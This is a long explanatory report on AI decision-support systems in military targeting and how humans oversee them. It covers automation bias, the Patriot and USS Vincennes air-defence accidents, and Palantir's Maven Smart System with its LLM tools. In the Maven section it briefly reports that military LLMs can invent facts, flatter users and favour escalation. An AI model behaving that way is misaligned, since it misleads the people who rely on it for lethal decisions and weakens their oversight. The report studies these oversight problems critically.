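# AI Recommendation and Analytics Systems in Military Intelligence and Communications, and Their Human Oversight

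## What these systems do and where people decide

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers findings, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort surveillance video, work through intercepted messages, propose targets and draft plans. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the 1970s, when the software relied on complex decision trees. Newer systems mostly use machine learning, in which the software derives its own rules from a large number of examples. An engineer can read a hand-written rule and explain why it produced a result. This is harder with a learned rule, because the software labels an object "missile" when it looks enough like the objects with that label in the training data, and no one has specified how close the resemblance must be.

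Several armed forces now use such software in war. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool and query battlefield sensor data, Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and the US military reportedly relied on its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. The paper adds that most military systems of this kind are still in research and development. Israel says that a person must approve every attack, and the United States has policies meant to keep the use of force under human oversight. Human oversight here means the arrangements by which people can check, correct, refuse and answer for what a system recommends. How much control these arrangements give people depends on what the software has already done by the time a person looks at the result.

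### From a drone image to a strike

Targeting doctrine varies between armed forces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. In the first, commanders set objectives. In the second, staffs identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. In the third, forces carry out the mission, and in the fourth, its effect is assessed. In practice, the phases overlap, and later ones can lead back to earlier ones. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it may have started in the first or second.

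In an imagined case, a drone films a truck parked beside a low building at the edge of a town. Before the camera records anything, a commander has set objectives that make the area important, and someone has decided to send the drone there. That choice limits everything that follows, because software can find things only in areas a sensor has covered.

A drone sends back more video than analysts can watch. Computer vision, machine learning that finds and labels objects in images, scans the frames, draws a box around an object such as a truck, and attaches a label and usually a confidence figure. A person sets the confidence threshold below which the software shows nothing. Raising the threshold improves precision, the share of flagged items that are correct, but causes the system to miss more real vehicles. The analyst can check a flagged item fairly easily because the image is visible inside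 the box.

The detector may still fail for reasons that no analyst can see in a single frame. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research on detecting flooded buildings from above. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. A system that worked well in one theatre of war therefore needs to be tested again in the next.

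The next step is analysis, which includes data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors and databases into one picture. The US company Palantir sells a data fusion platform called MetaConstellation. According to Wood and colleagues, it takes in satellite and radar data, acoustic sensor data, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, runs separate models on the different streams, and notifies users when the data meet conditions they have set. Another company, Primer, markets software for processing intercepted audio. Primer says it filters out music and non-Russian speech, then translates and summarises the remaining Russian. In the truck example, a satellite pass might show that the truck came from a depot, and someone on an intercepted call might mention a delivery. A large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions, summarise and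 draft, could then write a paragraph connecting the two.

The analyst has to work out what the label means, because a correctly labelled "truck" could be carrying shells or flour. Many objects become lawful targets only because of how people use them, and the software is weakest at judging that use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war, gives an example in its blog post *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025). A system used to find temporary command centres may mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data reflect local religious or cultural practice poorly.

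If the analyst concludes that the truck belongs to an enemy supply unit, the staff can nominate it as a target. Software can also nominate targets, by ranking candidates or proposing them outright. During target vetting and validation, the staff then check that the intelligence about the target is accurate and that attacking it is lawful and within orders. They also match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) lists both of these tasks among the common uses of decision-support software. The estimate of civilian harm depends heavily on how many people are in nearby buildings, and that number is often an assumption. If the number is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, and nothing on the screen will show the error.

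The commander then approves or refuses. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires a judgement on whether the truck is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions. The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements, in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. A commander may consider the output of a target-recognition or damage-estimation tool, but in the ICRC's view, relying on one such output alone would probably not meet the duty to assess all available information.

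### Four kinds of output

The software on this path can show a person four kinds of output: a detection, a score or ranking, a recommended action, or generated text. One product may produce all four, so it makes more sense to sort by output than by product.

A detection is a narrow claim, such as that a truck is at particular coordinates. Anyone with the image and some training can check it and disagree.

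Scores and rankings are harder to challenge. A score for a person or a building condenses many inputs. Lavender's included call patterns, social media links and changes of address, according to Israeli intelligence personnel who spoke to reporters. A reviewer who sees only the score would have to go back to the underlying records to test it. A ranking also always puts something first, so the building ranked most suspicious in a list of sixty may still be a school.

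Some systems recommend an action as well as describing the situation. The ICRC contrasts a system that classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that reports 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat, and recommends striking it with long-range artillery. The second output contains at least five claims: that the vehicle is a tank, that it is the enemy's, that it poses a threat, that artillery is the right weapon, and that striking is better than waiting. The 85% figure covers at most the first three. The same applies on a larger scale to software that proposes a course of action, which is one of the alternative plans a staff presents to a commander.

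Generated text is the newest of the four and perhaps the easiest to misjudge, since an LLM writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that these models can present incorrect information confidently and invent justifications for it. They can also omit important information. If a summary of forty intercepted calls leaves out the one that contradicts the others, it can still read well, and the reader will find the omission only by going back to the calls. Probasco and colleagues also object to the breadth of some early demonstrations, in which one chat interface identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands to remote vehicles. Operators who cannot tell which of these tasks have been tested will tend to use the system for all of them.

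None of these outputs fires a weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, identifies and attacks targets without further human input. Such a system need not use machine learning, and some classifications include landmines. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the main practical difference is how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. States have negotiated over autonomous weapons for years, and the Pentagon has a directive on them, but advisory software has received much less separate attention.

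The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is less firm than the definitions suggest. Some Ukrainian drones carry modules that complete an attack if jamming cuts the radio link to the operator, so the same drone can fall on either side of the boundary depending on whether the link holds. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds is formally using a decision-support system, but this differs very little from using an autonomous weapon.

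### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the military example of US Army Patriot air-defence crews, who in 2003 fired on friendly aircraft that the system had classed as incoming missiles. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine flagged nothing. For example, an analyst might check the box the system drew around a truck but never look at the unmarked corner of the frame, where a family is sitting. Omissions are probably harder to study after the fact, because there is no alert or recommendation to review.

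Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

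A bad outcome does not prove either fault. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and an officer has no better information and no time to get any, following it is reasonable, even though the officer will be wrong five times in 100. The word "bias" applies when people rely on the system more than its record justifies, or skip a check they could have made.

Research suggests that better software can make over-reliance worse. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the experimental literature and reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite this finding in their discussion of military systems.

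The likely reason is that checking takes effort and, when a system is accurate, rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations a day. If the system's precision is 70%, she finds 60 mistakes a day, so she has good reason to stay alert. At 99% she finds two, and after a week of checking answers that are nearly all correct, she may well stop looking. If nobody checked either system, the more accurate one would still let through far fewer errors, but its accuracy weakens the human review that people cite as the safeguard.

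A medical experiment shows how quickly this can happen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it. The product was a simulation with a high error rate, so these figures are weak evidence about daily practice in a clinic, let alone in a targeting cell.

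The evidence that accurate systems lead people to over-rely on them is mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment in which participants trusted highly reliable automation more and worked faster with it, but rejected its wrong advice as often as wrong advice from a less reliable version. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed errors that the software failed to flag and acted on false alerts, but correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. Overall, high accuracy looks like a risk factor for over-reliance, but that risk seems a poor reason to prefer a less accurate system.

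### Approving and checking

A person can approve a recommendation by pressing a button, but checking it takes time, information that the system did not supply, and enough knowledge to interpret that information. Procedures often record only the approval, not whether anyone checked the recommendation.

Researchers call the difficulty of checking "verification complexity". Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers and kept 40. They found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, such as flying a plane, with which it had mainly been associated. In the single-task cases, people typically had to diagnose something and verification was difficult, as in much intelligence analysis. They also warn that the studies report the bias inconsistently and that few tested its statistical significance against a control group.

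Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 later studies and concluded that having a system explain its output, an obvious remedy, often makes it more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are overly technical or very simple can even strengthen misplaced trust. More effort spent on verification did reduce complacency, so they recommend designs that push users to check for themselves. It is still unclear how to achieve that, as the electronic prescribing study notes that the interventions tested up to then, including those aimed at verification, had little success.

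When a military system merges steps that separate people used to perform, the person at the end may only get to decide whether to trust the combined result. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC describes this as a human role reduced to approving or negating a proposed plan. It also cites estimates that target search and analysis could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes. That leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake. The ICRC points out that armed forces themselves recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

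Four questions help to tell a working check from a formality, in old accidents as well as in current systems:

- **What did the system produce?** A box on an image asks much less of a reviewer than a recommendation to strike.
- **What could the reviewer verify independently?** The ICRC wants users to be able to cross-check an output against another source. A second source that draws on the same sensor, or on the same outdated database, will repeat the first one's error and look like confirmation.
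- **How much time was there?** The relevant figure is the time per decision under real workload, which may be far shorter than the time that a procedure allows on paper.
- **Who could refuse, and who answered for the result?** A right to refuse is worth little to a junior officer who must justify every refusal and no approval. As for responsibility, the ICRC holds that it stays with the individuals who decide and with their commanders, and that nobody can transfer it to software. It concedes that the way these systems work may make it harder to hold any one person criminally responsible.

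## Two air-defence disasters: Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

Two American air-defence accidents come up often in discussions of human oversight. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Navy's Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the war in Iraq, Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

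Patriot and Aegis, the system on the Vincennes, both use radar to find and track aircraft and missiles, help a crew sort them into friendly, unknown and hostile, and guide interceptor missiles towards a target. A crew can make each decision itself, or let the system fire at anything that meets set criteria unless someone stops it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues use Patriot as an example of people trusting a machine too much, and the Vincennes as an example of trusting one too little. The first description is fairly accurate, but the second needs correcting.

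### Patriot in Iraq

The two aircraft were a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and Patriot had classified both as threats. In a third friendly-fire incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.

A Patriot crew set how the system identified tracks (objects the radar was following) and how it fired. In manual identification, an operator labelled each track friend, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. In automatic identification, software assigned the labels using the same kinds of information. In the semi-automatic firing mode, the system ranked the threats, but a person had to launch the missile. In the automatic mode, the system launched unless a person intervened.

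The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. This argument is sensible for ballistic missiles but weaker when many of the objects on the radar are allied aircraft.

Patriot did not always fire by itself, however. According to Kahn and colleagues, it was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, and an operator confirmed the attack without noticing that the track was wrongly identified.

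It is less clear how the operator could have checked better. The operator could have rechecked the track's speed, position and identification response, but the software had used the same data. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio query, which a transponder on the aircraft answers. A friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder may not answer, just as an enemy might not. A report from another radar or a call to an air controller might have helped, if the crew had time.

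*What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives a more damning account, drawn from earlier work, in which the operators followed the system's classification even though they had noticed that it was unreliable and that some displays were wrong. The paper distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person fails to look at available evidence against the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the person sees that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The Patriot crews may not fit the strong form even though they knew of these faults, because knowing that a display is sometimes wrong is different from having evidence that it is wrong about a particular aircraft. Neither account gives the crews' decision times, so it is hard to tell whether they misplaced their trust or lacked the time to check.

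In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It described the accidents using the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some failures were human and others mechanical. The board considered the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission.

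Critics also blamed the training, which relied more on rote drills than on practising judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably made this worse. Crews had learned to react fast and engage early, and had little reason to question a system widely believed to have worked well. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice automatic.

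### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Much more is public about the Vincennes, because the ship recorded its own data. Rear Admiral Fogarty of the US Navy led the official inquiry, and *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments.

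On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airfield with the Iranian military, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's Aegis system detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every track that originated in Iran.

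About three minutes later, the sailor supervising identification reported a possible F-14. He had seen an IFF response in Mode II, code 1100, which was associated with Iranian F-14s in the ship's intelligence. Aegis recorded only the airliner's real response, Mode III, code 6760. Civilian aircraft use Mode III, but military aircraft can use it too.

The false match came from a separate indicator, whose readings the system did not always connect to a track. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator kept collecting responses from Bandar Abbas until someone moved its collection area by hand. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the Mode II signal, and that atmospheric conditions that day could have carried it to the ship.

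The crew did try to identify the aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The sailor found nothing, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew also radioed repeated warnings and got no answer.

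One officer told Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two crew members believed the aircraft was an Iranian airline flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because of how far it would pass from his ship.

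The altitude reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track information to the ship's decision-makers, began reporting that the aircraft was descending when it was still climbing. The table compares the data on the tapes with the crew's reports and recollections.

| | Aegis data | Crew's account |
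|---|---|---|
| IFF response | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, associated with F-14s |
| Altitude | Rising: about 11,000 feet at 15 nautical miles and 12,950 feet at launch | Falling; some recalled between 6,000 and 8,000 feet at launch |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots in the ship's report afterwards |
| Course | Between about 202 and 211 degrees, inside the air corridor | Veering into an attack position |

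Rogers's main air-warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. The adviser later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers was watching the gunboat fight on a large screen that could not display altitude, and he relied on what his team told him.

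Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation: once the coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty considered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator misread his display and mistook range for altitude. A supervisor also misremembered the altitude as 7,800 feet, which the aircraft reached only as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

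Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles but waited. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the real decision. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had sent books and equipment falling around the crew. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

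### What Aegis did and did not identify

*What is Human in Judgment*, by Kahn and colleagues, says that the crew overrode a correct identification. Its only source for this is *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief also by Kahn and colleagues, which says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The Navy's data show that the aircraft was climbing, but not that Aegis had identified it as civilian.

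In his comments on the inquiry, Crowe wrote that "AEGIS was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not even tell how large a contact was. The ship's doctrine included an automatic rule that could label some unidentified tracks as assumed enemies, but it applied to objects above 55,000 feet travelling at 1,150 knots or more, and Flight 655 stayed well below both figures.

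The Mode III response did not show whether the aircraft was a fighter either, since a fighter could also send one. Crowe wrote that the sensors gave no clear information that the aircraft was not an F-14. The ship's large display was misleading because an operator had tagged the track as an F-14, so anyone who trusted the label on the screen would have been trusting a crewmate's mistake.

The claim probably grew out of the inquiry's conclusion. After the shootdown, investigators used the tapes, together with information from the Sides and intelligence sources, to establish that Flight 655 had been on a normal commercial flight. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, published in 1988 before the report was released, described an inquiry that blamed the operators and cleared the equipment. Readers could easily have taken this to mean that the equipment had identified the aircraft as an airliner,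 but the evidence supports only the conclusion that the equipment worked.

Fogarty believed Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the information from his combat system. The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought correct altitude data would probably not have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and so much else looked threatening.

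The Vincennes is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. Aegis gave no advice that the aircraft was an airliner, so the crew had none to reject. They had accurate measurements but did not use them properly, partly because the most important one was missing from the screen the captain was watching. They also relied too readily on a reading from another piece of equipment, the IFF indicator.

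The remedies reflected this mixture of causes, and nobody was disciplined. Crowe recommended that the large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported plans to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Crist also ordered a correction to the rule that classed every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

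### How the Army and the Navy used similar systems

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services because their equipment offered similar choices. Like Patriot, Aegis could identify tracks automatically, point out threats for a person to engage, or fire without further approval. The services differed in what they expected people to do with those functions.

The Army favoured automatic operation and drilled its crews to respond quickly. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they could do this manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned sailors that IFF equipment might malfunction and told them to have other air units look at a contact if possible. On this reading, the Army encouraged trust in the system, while the Navy encouraged trust in people. Patriot operators then accepted a wrong classification, and the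 officers on the Vincennes accepted wrong reports from their colleagues.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The Navy manual came out three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. The crews also faced different situations, since Patriot doctrine had to deal with ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle close to an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Two accidents are too few to separate the effects of training from the effects of those conditions.

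The Navy's rules and a hostile classification on a Patriot screen both gave a crew a default assumption when it did not know what an aircraft was. The contrast between trusting people and trusting machines also leaves out this similarity. Under the orders in the Gulf, an unidentified aircraft from Iran was treated as an enemy. Even under the 1991 manual, which was cautious about equipment, sailors were to assume that a contact was hostile if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF response. Crowe said Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise. In both services, a person had the power to hold fire, but the procedures made doubt a weak reason for doing so.

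The two accidents show that a person with the final decision can fail by accepting a machine's error or by missing accurate data from the machine. Doctrine and training affect which failure is more likely, because they determine the default mode, how many people check and which habits a crew practises. A commander who responds to an accident like the Patriot's by telling crews to trust their own judgement may make one like the Vincennes's more likely, unless the crews also get the right information in a form they can use under pressure.

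The two cases are harder to apply to machine learning. Patriot and Aegis applied human-written criteria to measurements such as speed and position. After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators could replay the data and find where a report diverged from it. Even a perfect recording might not explain why a learned classifier assigned a particular label. The cases also don't show how often machine learning errs, or whether people would trust a learned system more or less than a rule-based one. To measure these things, researchers would need to record many decisions, including those where the machine was right and nothing went wrong.

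## Maven Smart System: from sensor data to a recommended strike

Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main decision-support system today, draws on sensors across a whole theatre of war, whereas Patriot and Aegis drew mainly on the radars of one battery or one ship. Its computer-vision models pick out possible targets, and a user can then choose a weapon and order a strike on the same screen.

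### The programme and the software

People use the name "Maven" for two things. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it day to day. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

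MSS is a software platform that came out of Project Maven. The programme also covers other work, including the target-recognition models whose detections appear in MSS, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir supplies the platform, but *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies in the development effort, and some of its interviewees put the number as high as 70. A wrong label in MSS may therefore come from a model that Palantir did not build.

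The project's purpose also shifted early. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to it, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. He partnered with the XVIII Airborne Corps, a formation that deploys at short notice, and the corps' artillery staff developed MSS through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) cites Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, as saying that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and take AI straight to operations. Analysts still review images in MSS, but the people who choose targets and fire weapons now work in the same system.

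### From sensor feeds to a shared map

At US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The data includes drone video, satellite images, radar images taken through cloud, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. The system can also take in social media posts and location data from mobile phones.

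Many of these sensors store data in formats that other systems cannot easily read. Before MSS, an analyst might have had to consult several unconnected systems, and sometimes printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said his people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Analysts also had more data than they could review. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the company's images.

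Computer vision models first scan images and live video for objects such as tanks, aircraft and rocket launchers, and MSS draws a yellow box around each possible target. The models can also detect changes, such as a build-up of equipment that may indicate a new base. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, adds that the map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue. These outlines presumably depend on existing records, so a school that isn't recorded as one would have no outline.

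The detections appear on a live map that all users share. Each user's role and security clearance determine what they can see, so an artillery officer and a visiting ally may see different versions.

An analyst is then supposed to check the software's labels and confirm or reject them, a step that CSIS calls quick and straightforward. Target vetting and validation still follow, and MSS sends the strike request up the chain of command for approval. In the exercises, soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding and locating possible targets, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking those by importance, assigning them to firing units and firing. Analysts could then store their damage assessments in the same system.

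### Choosing a weapon and sending the order

Once a user selects a target, MSS can propose and rank the aircraft, launchers or other weapons available to strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensor feeds. CSIS does not include expected harm to civilians in its examples of what users compare, though MSS does show information about civilian populations in the same interface. The top-ranked option may therefore be the fastest but not the one that puts the fewest people at risk.

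The system's first users had a simpler version. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces Bloomberg's description of a summer 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers agreed it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

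Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said in March 2026 that the steps from identifying a target to acting on it had previously taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Each transfer was slow and gave someone a chance to copy a coordinate wrongly, but it also let another person see the target and possibly notice a problem. MSS removes the copying errors, but it also removes that extra review unless a unit builds a separate check into its procedure.

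Palantir says customers can automate much of the remaining process. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports on conversations with company representatives in May 2026. In trials, a soldier approved a target and passed on the data from a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a person remains involved and that each military decides how much to automate, within the law.

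In the aircraft example, a soldier approves the target and a pilot releases the missile, but these two decisions may not amount to two checks. A pilot who sees only the coordinates and target type that the software sent can refuse but has little basis for doing so. The soldier may have seen more, depending on how much of the underlying imagery reaches the soldier's phone.

### Questions in plain language

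Palantir most recently added LLMs to MSS, connecting them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe three of the platform's tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people build functions that use an LLM without writing code.

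Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that LLMs can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. For instance, an analyst could ask which depots had unusual truck traffic that week and get a written answer.

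An LLM's answer about Maven's detections also depends on the vision model that made them, and either model can be wrong. If the vision model has mistaken farm vehicles for military trucks, the LLM may find a convincing pattern in the mistakes. The analyst can open the images behind the answer, but checking a pattern across thousands of detections takes much longer than checking one. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), a summary of an interview with Manson, reports that the military knows these models can invent facts, flatter their users and favour escalation, but has no sufficient fix yet.

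There is little public evidence of what the LLM tools do, and much of it comes from Palantir, which sells them. Palantir's best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed an analyst asking an assistant about battlefield conditions and receiving proposed courses of action, but these features were still planned. A Palantir blog post from March 2026 describes something closer to a working product, in which an assistant took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

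These tools have used Anthropic's Claude model, which Palantir brought to classified networks under a partnership it announced in November 2024. The Pentagon has since had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use and may switch to another supplier. A new model can fail in different ways, so the military would need to test the tools again even if the interface stayed the same.

The NGA has also planned intelligence products that software would generate entirely, but it is unclear how far the agency has carried this out. CSIS describes LLM tools that answer questions, search documents and suggest next steps for a user who then uses the result. It does not describe finished intelligence reports that reach a commander without an analyst's review. The commander would be the first person able to catch a mistake in such a report, and usually has less time and less access to the raw data than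 an analyst.

### What the speed figures measure

The best-known claim about MSS is Probasco's report that about 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022 and notes that the corps' first test of MSS, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

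It is hard to say exactly what the corps matched, because *Building the Tech Coalition* is about how the Army developed the software and gives no measure of performance, such as targets per hour or the share of targets that were correct. The research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. It is also unclear whether the 20 include the company engineers whom the researchers saw working beside the soldiers. The figure is good evidence that MSS saves a great deal of labour, but it does not show whether the smaller team made better or worse decisions.

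Army leaders wanted to go much further and choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. People sometimes quote this goal as if it were a result. If 20 people divided the work equally and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The second claim comes from the 2026 war in Iran. CSIS writes that MSS helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* cites Central Command's total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, has said AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds.

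It is unclear how much of the first day's total was due to MSS. Manson, who has reported in detail on the system's use in the war, told Hendrix that the figure of 1,000 "doesn't have to be because of AI". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the United States had built up lists of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and that AI mostly helps with targets that are unknown or moving. Staffs could therefore have prepared many of the first day's strikes long before the war. MSS may still have sped up the work of matching those targets with aircraft and tracking the results, but that is different from finding 1,000 targets in a day.

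*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) makes the broader claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes in Iran. But the Reuters report it links to is from 20 March, when the total was probably well below 13,500. Even if the claim is right, "supported" could mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

The third claim, which an unnamed NGA official made to Manson, is that LLMs make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media may be giving the same estimate when it reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added LLMs and 5,000 afterwards. Nobody has published a test behind either version. "Process" is also vague, since software can display 5,000 candidates in a day without anyone examining them properly.

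If the number of reviewers stays the same, going from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 leaves them less time to check each target and more mistakes to find. Suppose ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift. They have just under five minutes per target at 1,000 a day and less than one minute at 5,000. If 98% of the proposed targets are correct at both volumes, the number of wrong ones rises from 20 a day to 100.

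### How accurate the detections are

The most widely quoted accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's 2024 report. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven's software about 60% of the time. In snow, the software's rate fell to 30%. The training data contained a lot of desert, which probably explains some of the drop. According to Manson's book, the first generation of models scored below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

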